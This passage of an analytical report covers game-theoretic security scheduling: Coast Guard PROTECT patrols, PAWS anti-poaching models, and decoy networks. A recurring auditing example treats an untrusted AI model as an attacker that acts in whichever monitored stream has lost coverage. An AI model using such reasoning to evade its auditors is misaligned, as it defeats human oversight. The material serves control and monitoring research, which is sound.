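| 0.50, MATCH | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.21 |

The plan fitted to λ = 0.76 gains only 0.01 over the slight shift if the model is right, and loses 1.66 if the attacker calculates perfectly. MATCH gives up some payoff in the first two columns but never falls below 1.21 in any of them. The SUQR attacker prefers target 1, which offers the larger reward, and an equal split is almost the best plan against that attacker. A defender with plenty of data on the actual attackers can do better by modeling them, as happened with the new weights in the games with 24 targets. The hedge is safer when the defender has little data, or only data on other attackers.

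### Attackers who learn

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, players did not learn whether they had succeeded until the end of the session. This kept the results of one game from influencing the next, but real offenders often try again after learning how an attempt went. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues studied repeated games and argued that existing models ignored how attackers respond to past successes and failures.

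An attacker who already knows the coverage learns nothing about it from being caught once, so a perfectly rational one would choose the same way next time. A person may well avoid similar targets. SHARP, the model Kar and colleagues proposed, adjusts its predictions for past successes and failures. Like prospect theory, it also includes a curve for how people perceive probabilities.

Kar and colleagues also dispute the assumption that enough data from the first rounds will produce a reliable model. They found that the main problem was the narrow range of targets attackers had encountered, rather than the amount of data. If a defender always guards the richest targets heavily, the attacks will show how people treat rich, well-guarded targets and poor, exposed ones, but not how they would treat a rich, exposed one. More attacks under the same schedule would not help. The defender has to vary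 the coverage to find out, which may mean accepting some losses.

The researchers tested SHARP against earlier models in experiments that each lasted several weeks, with a separate group of Mechanical Turk players for each model. Separate groups matter because a defender's schedule influences the attacks used to compute the next schedule, so replaying old attacks is not enough to test a new model fairly. SHARP did better overall, and did so again in a later test with wildlife security experts in Indonesia.

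Players also learned over time in a game about attacking a computer network that contained decoys. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* found that two learning models best reproduced how their behavior changed. One was a version of Thompson sampling, which chooses an option more often the more likely it seems to be the best. The other was instance-based learning, which estimates an option's value from remembered outcomes in similar situations.

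### From volunteers to real attackers

The stakes in these games were small. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, a point was worth one cent, and players earned an average bonus of $1.45 for all 40 games. The games took about 28 minutes in total, whereas someone planning a real attack might spend months on a single choice.

Nguyen and colleagues addressed part of this problem by recruiting 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Under ordinary quantal response, their λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers in the same games, so the experts played somewhat better but far from perfectly. Schedules based on SUQR did better against them than DOBSS schedules in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so in 19, even though the SUQR weights had been fitted to other people. SUQR's advantage over MATCH shrank, as the table shows. This is encouraging evidence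 that professionals make some of the same mistakes, though the experts were still playing a short game with payoffs set by someone else.

The experimenters told both the players and the algorithms exactly what each target was worth, whereas ARMOR had to rely on officials' guesses about what attackers wanted. This may be the biggest difference from real security work. Players also had to attack something, so the experiments could not measure deterrence. Each player decided alone, but Tambe and colleagues point out that real attackers may belong to groups with their own social and cultural biases, and that defenders may have very little data to estimate any of this from.

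The comparisons between algorithms also call for some caution. Tambe coauthored all five main studies, and the newest method performed best in each. The researchers often chose payoffs for which the competing schedules differed most, which is an efficient way to distinguish the methods but exaggerates how much the choice between them would matter in a typical case.

The experiments give much stronger evidence against assuming a perfect attacker than for any particular replacement. DOBSS, which makes that assumption, did badly against students, online workers and intelligence experts, but the fitted value of λ varied more than a hundredfold across sets of payoffs. The fitted values are even less likely to apply to an untrusted AI model, whose mistakes may be quite different from a person's, so researchers have begun to estimate λ for language models directly. A defender who used the human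 value against an AI that calculates better than people would do worse than predicted, as with the first plan in the two-target game, which was predicted to yield 1.46 but yielded 0.52.

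## Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbor

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began scheduling its patrols of Boston harbor with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), a program that Tambe's group had developed with Coast Guard analysts. ARMOR and IRIS both assumed that an attacker would calculate perfectly, but PROTECT used quantal response, which assumes that an attacker makes mistakes. In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues say they believe PROTECT was the first deployed security system to make that assumption.

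The Coast Guard oversees 361 ports and doesn't have enough boats to watch every important site around the clock. Its planners considered every US port for the test and chose Boston because the harbor is fairly simple and contains a mix of critical infrastructure, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*. The University of Southern California's *From airports to ocean* (2011) reports that the trial lasted two months and involved five to ten response boats and one cutter.

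### Turning a harbor into a game

The researchers first let patrols travel between almost any two targets. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs and didn't account for crews often being able to watch several targets at once. The Coast Guard also saw it as micromanagement. The researchers then grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A patrol starts at the base area, moves between neighboring areas, and returns within a time limit.

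At each area the crew does one of several activities, such as passing through, observing, or questioning people. Longer activities are more likely to stop an attack, so a visit can partially cover a target. The defender's payoff is the same weighted average as in the airport game, with the activity's chance of stopping an attack in place of the coverage probability. For example, if stopping the attack is worth 150, failing to stop it is worth −50, and the activity works half the time, the payoff is 50. A target's coverage is the chance of stopping an attack there, averaged over all patrols. If half the patrols visit a target and each visit has a 60% chance of stopping an attack, coverage is 30%.

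The number of possible patrols grows very quickly with the time limit, so PROTECT shortens the list in two ways. It first merges patrols that carry out the same activities in the same areas in a different order. If a patrol visits an area twice, only the more effective activity counts. PROTECT then removes any patrol that is dominated, meaning that another patrol protects every target at least as well and some target better. Shieh and colleagues illustrate this with six patrols, which merge into three. The table gives the defender's payoff for an attack on each target.

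| Activities | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short in areas 1 and 2 | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
| Long in area 1, short in area 2 | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| Short in areas 1, 2 and 3 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

The second patrol dominates the first, so the first drops off the list. The third stays because only it protects target 4. With patrols limited to 90 minutes in Boston, shortening the list this way reduced memory use from 540 megabytes to 20.

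Finding the best mixture of patrols is still difficult, because quantal response makes the defender's payoff a ratio of exponential functions. PROTECT's algorithm, PASAQ, tries a payoff and checks whether any mixture can achieve it, then tries a higher one if so and a lower one if not. To simplify each check, PASAQ approximates the exponential curves with short line segments, and using more segments brings the answer closer to the optimum. The program then draws patrols from the mixture, choosing their order and starting hour at random.

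The attacker in this game chooses a target but not a time. A real attacker could watch a patrol boat leave and strike right after. Shieh and colleagues left this kind of real-time surveillance for future work.

### Choosing λ without any attacks

Risk analysts hired for the project valued Boston's targets by the economic damage, injuries and deaths an attack could cause. The researchers had much less evidence for setting the rationality parameter, λ. In Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), Tambe describes a severe shortage of historical data for ports. The laboratory estimates of λ could not replace that data because they came from different players and a different scale of payoffs.

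*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes how the team chose a value for λ, which is 0 for a random attacker and infinity for a perfectly rational one. After discussions with Coast Guard experts, the team ruled out both extremes. The experts suggested a broad range in between. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 0.5 chose almost at random, and one with a λ of 4 concentrated on a single target, so the team took these values as the limits. It computed a patrol plan for each of several values of λ and tested every plan against attackers spread evenly over the range. The plan for a λ of 1.5 gave the best average result.

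The value 1.5 is therefore a compromise between possible attackers, not an estimate of how well any terrorist group calculates. It depends on the limits of the range and on treating every value between them as equally likely. In the two-stream auditing example, with harms of 10 and 4, the same procedure gives a λ of about 2.2 for a range of 0.5 to 4, but about 1.2 if the range stops at 2.

But the resulting plans are almost identical, with coverage of stream A at 73% in one and 74% in the other. A planner who has no data to estimate a parameter can still check whether the decision depends on it, and in this example it hardly does. The airport section's two-target game is much more sensitive to small changes, since a shift of 0.02 in coverage can make a perfect attacker switch targets. Shieh and colleagues call the selection of λ "a complex issue" and a priority for future work.

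### Simulated attacks on Boston

Shieh and colleagues compared PROTECT's plan with three others, using Boston's payoffs and simulated attackers with λ between 0 and 6. Uniform random patrols and a plan designed for a random attacker both did well when λ was 0 but much worse as λ rose. The third plan came from DOBSS, ARMOR's algorithm for a perfect attacker, and PROTECT's plan did better than it for every λ from 0.5 to 4.

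Part of this advantage came from the simulation's setup, as in the calculations for ARMOR, because every simulated attacker followed the formula used to make the plan. The researchers had also chosen 1.5 for λ because it did well on average over that range. The comparison still shows that the plan could do well without the exact value of λ.

The team had also made the game zero-sum, mainly because estimating separate payoffs for the attacker would have taken more work. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's mistakes can only help the defender, so a plan made for a perfect attacker is guaranteed to do at least as well against an imperfect one. A plan based on quantal response gives up a little of that guarantee to gain more from mistakes. In the auditing example, planning for a λ of 1.5 reduces the loss by 0.03 if the model behaves that way, but increases it by 0.08 if the model calculates perfectly.

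Shieh and colleagues then added three kinds of error, averaging over 200 samples each time:

| Error | PROTECT's plan | Plan for a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker misjudges coverage by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Improves | Little change, or slightly worse |
| Actual coverage differs from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Gets worse | Gets worse by more |
| Attacker values the targets differently | Improves | Improves |

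With the second and third kinds of error, PROTECT's plan did better than the other plan at every λ tested. Errors in observation helped it because an attacker who misjudged the coverage sometimes chose a target where an attack did less harm. Under the other plan, the most likely targets were all equally bad for the defender, so it made little difference which of them the attacker chose. Noise in the attacker's payoffs helped both plans because the attacker no longer always chose the target that was worst for the defender. The test didn't add noise to the defender's payoffs, so it can't show how the plans would do if the risk analysts had misjudged the harm from an attack.

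Errors in carrying out the patrols matter most in practice, because the Coast Guard often has to call boats away for other work. The auditing example shows why these errors do so much damage to the plan built for a perfect attacker. That plan covers stream A 5/7 of the time, which makes the expected loss 2.86 in both streams. Suppose actual coverage of A is 0.1 higher or lower than planned, with equal probability, and the model can see which. If A gets too little coverage, the model acts there and the loss is 3.86. If A gets too much, B gets too little, so the model acts in B and the loss is 3.26. Either error raises the loss because the model acts in whichever stream has lost coverage, and the average loss is 3.56.

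If the planner instead covers A about 81% of the time, the expected loss is 3.26 in stream B and only 1.86 in stream A. The same errors change the loss in B to 2.86 or 3.66, but the model still has no reason to move to A, so the average stays at 3.26. PROTECT's plan for Boston also usually had just one worst target, so errors affected it less.

This isn't really evidence that attackers make mistakes, though, because the 81% plan is also the best one against a perfect attacker if the planner knows about the patrol errors in advance. Shieh and colleagues compared PROTECT with a plan that assumed both a perfect attacker and perfect patrols. A fairer comparison would have corrected the assumption about patrols separately.

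The weakness also differs from the problem with ties in the airport section. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all games where the best commitment is random, the follower has another equally good response that would leave the leader worse off. Zero-sum games like the Boston one are an exception, so it didn't matter how an attacker broke a tie. The damage came from missed patrols, which made some of the tied options better for the attacker than others.

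### Patrols before and after

According to Coast Guard records, crews before PROTECT made many visits on one day of the week and few on another, and the most-visited areas varied from day to day, although the value of the targets did not. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. Defense Media Network reported that crews also exceeded their required number of visits without extra boat hours. The published graphs leave out the actual counts for security reasons, and the team redrew the patrol areas in between, so outsiders can't compare the two periods area by area.

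A program that draws patrols at random and favors valuable targets will produce this change if crews follow it. The records are therefore better evidence that the schedules were practical than that they made the port safer. Practicality was still worth establishing, since the first Los Angeles Metro schedules had proved impractical. Before the results were in, Coast Guard analyst Craig Baldwin had named the crews' ability to keep to the schedule as one measure of success.

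Crews sometimes doubted that the schedules were random. One user noticed that in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and asked whether the program was broken. With one patrol a day and 24 equally likely starting hours, each hour has about an 8% chance of not being chosen in 60 days. On average, nearly two of the 24 hours would be missing, so this result was normal. Editing the schedule to look more random would have made it easier to predict.

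Crews also began to report illicit activity under PROTECT, having documented none before. An and colleagues treat these reports as evidence that PROTECT worked, but they don't say how many there were or what they involved. Boston is a busy port, so the earlier absence of reports probably means that crews weren't looking for such activity or weren't recording it. PROTECT gave them specific tasks, including questioning people, which could have increased reports even if crime and patrol routes had stayed the same. The Coast Guard could also have interpreted a fall in reports as success, by crediting deterrence.

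### The mock attacker team

To judge deterrence more directly, the Coast Guard used an Adversarial Perspective Team, which assessed the port as attackers with ties to al-Qaeda might see it. The team considered the attackers' aims, skills, resources and culture, screened possible attacks, and estimated how much the patrols would deter them. It assessed Boston before and after PROTECT and concluded that deterrence had increased.

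Mock attackers can evaluate a defense that nobody has attacked, which is a major advantage when real attacks are rare. They can also notice weaknesses that a game model leaves out, such as a predictable way of approaching a dock. But deterrence depends on what real terrorists believe, and the team of mock attackers could only offer an informed opinion about that. Shieh and colleagues don't report how the team did its scoring or how large the improvement was.

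The team was also partly assessing its own work. Its advice had helped persuade the researchers to stop modeling a perfect attacker, and it gave boat crews better guidance on how to patrol while PROTECT changed where and when they went. Shieh and colleagues credit the guidance and the software jointly with improving the patrols. Businesses in the port commented that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time", but more visible crews could have created that impression even without game-theoretic scheduling.

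No comparison port received only the guidance or only the new schedules. With 361 ports to choose from, the Coast Guard could have tried each change separately. It could also have given the team old and new patrol records without saying which were which, and asked it to predict the next patrol. That would at least have measured predictability without relying on the team's opinion of the program.

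### After the Boston trial

The project's focus moved to New York in February 2012. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) reported that Boston was still using PROTECT and that tests were under way in New York and Los Angeles/Long Beach. The U.S. Coast Guard (2013) announced in April that it was working to deploy the system in ports across the nation. The group also developed a version for boats that escort ferries, which Perrault and colleagues say protected ferries in New York, Boston and Houston.

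By June 2016, PROTECT was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty, and the Coast Guard was considering more ports. It is unclear whether any of those four ports still use it. In 2020, Perrault and colleagues said whether IRIS was still running but did not say whether PROTECT was. The U.S. Coast Guard still describes Boston as a user on an undated page on its current website, but the page repeats the 2012 text, including the plan to finish testing in New York and Los Angeles before a national release.

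## Anti-poaching patrols in Uganda and Cambodia

Park rangers have thousands of records of poaching to learn from, whereas the Coast Guard had no record of attacks on Boston harbor to show how attackers behave. Poachers set wire snares to catch animals for food or trade, and rangers remove the snares they find and note where they were. In 2014 Tambe's group introduced PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a program that uses these records to predict where poachers will strike and to plan patrols.

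*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls national parks in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Srepok is about the size of Rhode Island and had 72 rangers.

### From patrol records to a risk map

PAWS divides a park into one-kilometer squares and the year into three-month periods. GPS records show how far rangers traveled in each square and whether they found signs of poaching. The model combines these records with about 20 features of each square, such as slope, animal density, and distance to roads, rivers and villages. It also uses the previous period's patrol effort, because earlier patrols may have scared poachers away.

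| Protected area | Records over six years | Records with poaching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 18,254 | 2,602 | 14.3% |
| Queen Elizabeth | 19,864 | 937 | 4.7% |
| Srepok | 43,269 | 155 | 0.36% |

Although a recorded snare proves that someone was poaching, a patrol record with no snares is weak evidence that nobody was, because poachers hide their snares well and rangers follow only a few paths through each square. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault et al., 2020) cites an estimate that rangers remove only about 10% of snares.

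Suppose one square in five contains snares. If a quick patrol would notice them 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that they are there from 20% to 18%. If a thorough patrol would notice them 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to 5%.

PAWS therefore gives an empty record more weight when rangers covered more ground. It trains 10 or 20 models, all of which use every record of poaching. Each model leaves out empty records from squares where rangers traveled less than a cutoff distance, which differs between models. With cutoffs of 0, 1 and 2 kilometers, an empty record based on half a kilometer of patrolling would count in one model, and one based on 3 kilometers would count in all three. PAWS then combines the models' predictions, using the weights that work best on records held out of training.

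Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on data from later years. They measured AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random square where rangers found poaching than to one where they found none. Guessing would score 0.5. The version of PAWS that also estimates its own uncertainty averaged 0.70 at Murchison Falls, 0.72 at Queen Elizabeth and 0.78 at Srepok. Filtering the empty records by patrol effort raised scores by 0.10 on average.

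These scores measure how well PAWS predicts what rangers will find, which is not quite the same as where poachers go. If a square is full of snares but rangers barely search it, a low-risk prediction counts as correct.

The second half of PAWS plans routes that begin and end at a patrol post and maximize detections. Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty for squares where the prediction is uncertain, and report that this increases snare detection by an average of 30%. They calculated that figure by scoring the routes with the penalized formula, so it is not a count of extra snares found. The penalty also steers rangers away from places with few past records, where new data would help the model most.

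### Tests in the three parks

Rangers first tested the predictions for one month in two parts of Queen Elizabeth park. Xu and colleagues consider that trial inconclusive because it had no control group. *Taking it for a Test Drive*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, describes a larger test in the park from November 2016 to March 2017. Rangers patrolled 27 areas of 9 square kilometers each without knowing the model's predictions. Five areas were high-risk, meaning the model expected poaching in at least half of their squares, and 22 were low-risk.

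Rangers recorded snares 15 times over 130 kilometers walked in the high-risk areas (0.12 sightings per kilometer) and 4 times over 322 kilometers in the low-risk areas (0.01 per kilometer). The average for the whole park in the same months a year earlier was 0.04.

But the sightings came from only two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones, so the large difference in sightings depends heavily on two areas. If all 27 areas had been equally likely to contain snares, at least two of the five areas with sightings would still have been high-risk about 22% of the time.

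The tests at Murchison Falls and Srepok used three risk levels. The researchers again hid these levels from the rangers, and they chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled so that the model could not succeed by repeating familiar patterns.

| Trial | Predicted risk | Squares patrolled | Squares with poaching | Share | Kilometers per square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 | 33% | 4.0 |
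| | Medium | 21 | 5 | 24% | 1.5 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1.3 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 | 47% | 5.5 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 | 21% | 2.5 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 | 8% | 3.5 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 33% | 2.5 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 13% | 2.8 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0% | 2.3 |

The ranking was correct every time, and the differences were statistically significant in both parks. But at Murchison Falls, rangers searched the high-risk squares more thoroughly, which would have produced more finds there even if the risk were the same everywhere. In the first trial, low-risk squares had about twice as many finds per kilometer as high-risk ones. That comparison is somewhat biased against the high-risk squares, because a square counts only once no matter how many snares it contains. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rangers already had a good sense of where poachers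 go.

Srepok provides the best evidence because rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups. A second trial there, in February and March 2019, had a similar result, with poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk squares, 2 of 25 medium-risk squares and no low-risk squares.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. They found poaching in 32 squares that month, but only 19 squares in the test areas had poaching over two months, so some of the snares apparently came from elsewhere in the sanctuary. The number of rangers had also more than doubled since 2016, and in the dry season they can cross rivers that block them for the rest of the year. Xu and colleagues had criticized the first Queen Elizabeth trial for comparing its finds with historical averages, an objection that also applies here.

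Removing 1,000 snares very probably saved animals, but it doesn't show that poaching fell, because patrols would also find more snares if poachers set more. The field tests show that PAWS can distinguish riskier places from safer ones, but they were not designed to measure whether patrols reduce poaching.

### Less poaching here, more next door

If rangers remove only a tenth of the snares, patrols have to discourage poachers to make much difference. In their 2020 study, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in patrol records from the two Ugandan parks between 2010 and 2016. They modeled the log odds that rangers find poaching in a square as

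attractiveness of the square + β · (patrol effort now) + γ · (patrol effort before)

The model has to include current effort because rangers who search more find more. In the monthly data from Queen Elizabeth, the coefficient on current effort (β) was 1.07 and the coefficient on the previous month's effort (γ) was −0.165. An increase of one standard deviation in this month's patrolling therefore nearly tripled the odds of finding poaching, while the same increase last month reduced them by 15%. The estimate of γ was negative over every time span tested, ranging from −0.042 to −0.306.

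The study also reports deterrence at Murchison Falls, but its coefficients for the two parks are almost identical. In the year-by-year analysis, β is 2.159 and γ is −0.306 in both. Such a close match would be very surprising, because rangers found poaching three times as often at Murchison Falls. The published table may therefore contain an error, which makes it unwise to count the parks as two separate confirmations.

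Poachers seldom see the patrols. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth, 2,063 concerned poaching and only 111 were sightings of poachers. Xu and colleagues suggest that poachers notice patrols mainly when their snares disappear. In most of their comparisons, past finds predicted a larger drop in poaching than past patrol effort. But a snare that rangers have removed can't be found again the next month, so finds could fall even if poachers ignored patrols.

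Deterred poachers may just move elsewhere, as hijackers seem to have switched to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. Xu and colleagues found that rangers were more likely to find poaching in a square if they had found more of it in neighboring squares in the previous period. They interpret this as displacement, but the same poachers could have been working across several squares all along.

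In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with patrol effort in neighboring squares instead of past detections. The coefficient for neighboring patrols was again positive, between 0.39 and 0.70, while the coefficient for the square's own past patrols was about −0.10. This is better evidence of displacement, but it still isn't conclusive, because rangers go where they expect trouble and may have been following a hotspot as it moved. The two coefficients may also be on different scales, so their sizes don't show that displacement cancels out deterrence.

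Xu and colleagues then designed a patrol planner for rangers who are unsure how strongly poachers react. It minimizes the largest possible regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result possible if the poachers' reaction were known in advance. In the two-stream auditing example, if the model might either keep to its past rates or adapt, the plan with the smallest maximum regret covers stream A 64% of the time, and its regret is at most 0.77. The cautious split, which covers A 71% of the time, can have a regret of 0.86.

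### The field test as a natural experiment

Assigning patrols at random would be the ideal way to measure deterrence. *On the Effect of Ranger Patrols on Deterring Poaching* (Guo, 2022), a Harvard bachelor's thesis, used the Murchison Falls field test as a substitute. Because researchers had picked the test sites, an increase in patrols there was less likely to be a reaction to recent poaching.

In *Patrols Deter Poachers*, Guo, Xu and Perrault (2022) matched sites that had similar past patrols, predicted risk, and distances to the park boundary and patrol posts, but were patrolled different amounts during the test. Because rangers miss many snares, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate whether each site actually had any. They then compared poaching after the test with the change in patrol effort that the test had caused.

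Each extra unit of patrolling lowered the log odds of poaching by 0.313 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.578), which means 27% lower odds (5% to 44%). So patrols probably deter poachers, but the effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

The test was an imperfect experiment because rangers did not reach every selected site and spent more time in the high-risk ones. The result therefore depends on matching to remove any bias this caused. Also, if poachers move from the heavily patrolled sites to the comparison sites, poaching falls in one group and rises in the other, so the difference exaggerates how much patrols reduce poaching overall.

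The study was still under review in September 2025, according to a publication list from Columbia Engineering (2025), and Xu's website describes it as a working paper. An abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's calendar of talks, describes a version based on 12 years of data, in which one more kilometer of patrolling in a square reduces the probability of poaching in the next month by 45%. If the earlier unit of patrolling was also a kilometer, this estimate falls just outside the earlier interval. Patrols deter poaching in both versions, but the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the analysis.

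### Other attempts to detect deterrence

Park managers often judge patrols by plotting the signs of poaching found per unit of patrol effort against patrol effort, and treat a downward slope as evidence of deterrence. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, tested this method on simulated parks, where they knew whether patrols deterred anyone, and found it unreliable. For example, if a park hires more rangers over several years while demand for wild meat falls, the plot slopes downward even if the patrols have no effect.

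Dobson and colleagues recommend plotting changes instead, to see whether an increase in patrols from one period to the next precedes a drop in finds per unit of effort. In their simulations this worked well as long as they knew roughly how long poachers take to react.

Dancer, Keane and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, applied the improved method to records of 7,082 patrols in four real parks in Africa and Southeast Asia. More patrolling preceded a drop in snaring in one park and a drop in sightings of people in two. They could not tell whether the poachers had stopped or moved elsewhere. They also warned that the lack of a clear relationship between patrolling and later poaching in the other parks does not prove that patrols there had no deterrent effect.

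These mixed results don't contradict the Ugandan studies. Dancer and colleagues looked at whole parks, and poachers who move from one square to the next would barely affect a park's total. A fall in poaching within a single square is easier to detect, but it is less valuable if the poachers are still nearby.

Evidence from elsewhere is often weaker. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Intervention Summary* credits frequent patrols with reducing threats in Rwanda's Nyungwe National Park. Xu and colleagues (2020) object that the analysis behind this claim did not control for how thoroughly rangers were searching at the time. Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues point out in *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation* (2026) that researchers had not systematically examined the evidence that patrols reduce threats to wildlife.

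### Poachers with inside information

Rangers can also make poaching easier. Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues (2025), in *Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk*, mapped 104 rhinos poached from 2011 to 2021 in Sabi Sand, a private reserve in South Africa. Poaching was more likely near the five ranger camps, which the researchers had expected poachers might avoid, and less likely near tourist lodges and main roads.

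Internal investigations had found that some rangers told criminal groups where rhinos and patrols were. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that this explains the pattern, since rangers know most about the area around their own camp. A poacher with an informant among the rangers can learn where patrols will be, so randomizing the patrols is useless, as in the auditing example.

The pattern is unlikely to come from incomplete records. A dead rhino is much harder to overlook than a snare, and the reserve estimates that it finds at least 95% of carcasses within a month. The pattern could instead arise because the reserve built its camps in the most dangerous places. Kuiper and colleagues reply that the camps stayed put while the hotspots moved. This only partly answers the objection, because some places could be riskier on average even as hotspots come and go. As further evidence of collusion, they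 report that staff failed lie-detector tests more often when the tests followed a particular incident than when they were routine. Lie detectors are not very reliable, so collusion is a plausible but unproven explanation.

The shifting hotspots make poaching harder to predict in any case. Poachers killed no rhinos in one large part of Sabi Sand for 881 days, but killed 45 there during the rest of the study. A model trained only on that quiet period would have rated the area as safe.

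*Dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching*, from the Oxford conservation research group ICCS, describes a related study of reserves in the same region. Patrols, tracking dogs, helicopters and cameras contributed to more than 700 arrests, but the study found no statistical evidence that they significantly reduced poaching, possibly in part because of corruption and weak courts. According to UCT News' *UCT-led study finds dehorning rhinos reduces poaching*, removing rhinos' horns reduced poaching by 78% and used 1.2% of the protection budget, though poachers may have turned to rhinos with horns elsewhere.

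### Counting attacks with the defender's own records

Patrol records do not measure poaching directly. The number of finds is roughly

finds = attacks × chance of detection

and patrols affect both terms on the right. Suppose that the north and south of a park each contain 100 snares. Rangers spend most of their time in the north, where they find 20% of the snares, and find only 5% in the south. The log then shows 20 snares in the north and 5 in the south. A planner who reads these figures as attack rates would conclude that 80% of poaching happens in the north and send even more rangers there. The next log would be more lopsided still, and would seem to confirm the decision.

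Dividing each count by the chance of detection gives the correct 100 snares in each half. But the planner has to estimate that chance from data outside the log, for example by hiding dummy snares and counting how many the rangers find. PAWS avoids part of the problem by giving less weight to empty records from poorly searched squares, but it has no records from squares that nobody visits.

Even a perfect count would describe poaching only under the patrols in place at the time. Suppose the north would have had 200 snares without patrols, but its patrols scared off half the poachers, so its true count now equals the south's. A planner who moved rangers south to even out the coverage would bring those poachers back. The company's log in the auditing example had the same weakness, since it could not show what the model would do if the auditor moved. These problems arise even if poachers don't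 try to mislead the rangers.

The defender has to vary the patrols to learn how poachers respond, just as Kar and colleagues found with players in repeated laboratory games. The Murchison Falls test helped with this because it sent rangers to places they had seldom visited. AIhub's *Interview with Lily Xu* (2021) describes a later method for planning patrols that balances known hotspots against unexplored areas, which matters most in parks with only a few months of data.

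A park could also set aside a fixed share of its patrols for squares chosen at random. Those patrols would check places the model predicts are safe, and comparing later poaching in those squares with poaching elsewhere would help measure deterrence. But they would take time that rangers could spend where they expect to find snares. In the first Srepok trial, rangers traveled 84 kilometers through low-risk squares and found nothing.

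## Decoy networks and the limits of equilibrium

Besides guarding real targets, defenders of a computer network can add decoys, also called honeypots, that look like ordinary servers or devices. An intruder who attacks one wastes effort and risks exposure. Rahman and colleagues simulated networks with decoys to examine the assumptions behind a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in particular that an attacker who is indifferent between options chooses the one the defender prefers.

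The larger of the two networks has 16 nodes, each with a publicly documented security flaw. Three are servers with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a popular logging library, and two are gateways with Ripple20, a group of flaws in software that connects small devices to the internet. The defender chooses the probability of placing a decoy at each node. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where decoys have been placed, and picks one node to attack. Payoffs depend on the costs of decoys and attacks, and on ratings from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

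The defender loses roughly three times as much from an escape as it gains from a capture, and every plan compared had a negative average payoff. Always putting the decoy at the most valuable server gave −107.00, worse than the −97.75 from placing it uniformly at random, because the attacker went elsewhere. The equilibrium plan gave −76.92, at least in theory.

### Why the best plan leaves a tie

In the airport section's two-target game, the best plan makes the attacker exactly indifferent between the targets, and larger games work the same way. As long as the attacker's preferred target stays the same, shifting coverage changes the defender's payoff at a constant rate. A defender who gains from a shift should therefore continue until another target becomes equally attractive to the attacker or no coverage is left to move.

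Bulinski and colleagues proved that such ties nearly always occur when the best plan is random. They also show that the tied options rarely have almost the same value to the defender. For defender payoffs drawn at random between −W and W, where W is large, the chance that the best plan is random and its tied options differ in value to the defender by less than d is at most proportional to d/W.

The standard solution credits the defender with the best of the tied outcomes. Under quantal response, however, equally attractive targets are equally likely, however large λ is. Rahman and colleagues prove that as λ grows, the plan's payoff approaches the average over the tied targets. If T is the set of tied targets, |T| is their number, and D(t) is the defender's payoff from an attack on target t, the standard solution overstates the plan's value by

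overstatement = max D(t) − (1/|T|) · Σ D(t)

with both the maximum and the sum taken over T.

In the two-target game, the defender gets 25/11 (2.27) from an attack on target 2 and 7/11 (0.64) from an attack on target 1. The plan's nominal value of 2.27 assumes the attacker always chooses target 2. If the attacker chooses each target half the time, the defender averages only 16/11 (1.45), so the nominal value is overstated by 0.82, more than a third of its size.

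In the 16-node network, the equilibrium plan leaves the three Log4Shell servers and the two Ripple20 gateways tied as the attacker's best targets. The defender's payoff is −76.92 if a server is attacked and −78.2 if a gateway is, which averages −77.43 across the five nodes. Against simulated attackers, the plan scored between −77.41 and −77.45. The standard solution overstates the defender's payoff by much more, about 17 points, under an older version of CVSS that rates the nodes more alike. Nine nodes then tie, with payoffs to the defender from −63.1 down to −91.7.

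A very slight shift in coverage would steer a perfect attacker, but not one with a moderate λ. To make such an attacker choose target 2 nine times in ten, the defender must make it worth about 2.2/λ points more to the attacker than target 1. With λ = 10, this requires covering target 1 47% of the time, and an attack on target 2 is then worth 1.93 to the defender. With the laboratory value of 0.76, it requires 72% coverage, and an attack on target 2 is then worth −2.19 to the defender, who would do better not to steer.

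### Mistaken models of the attacker

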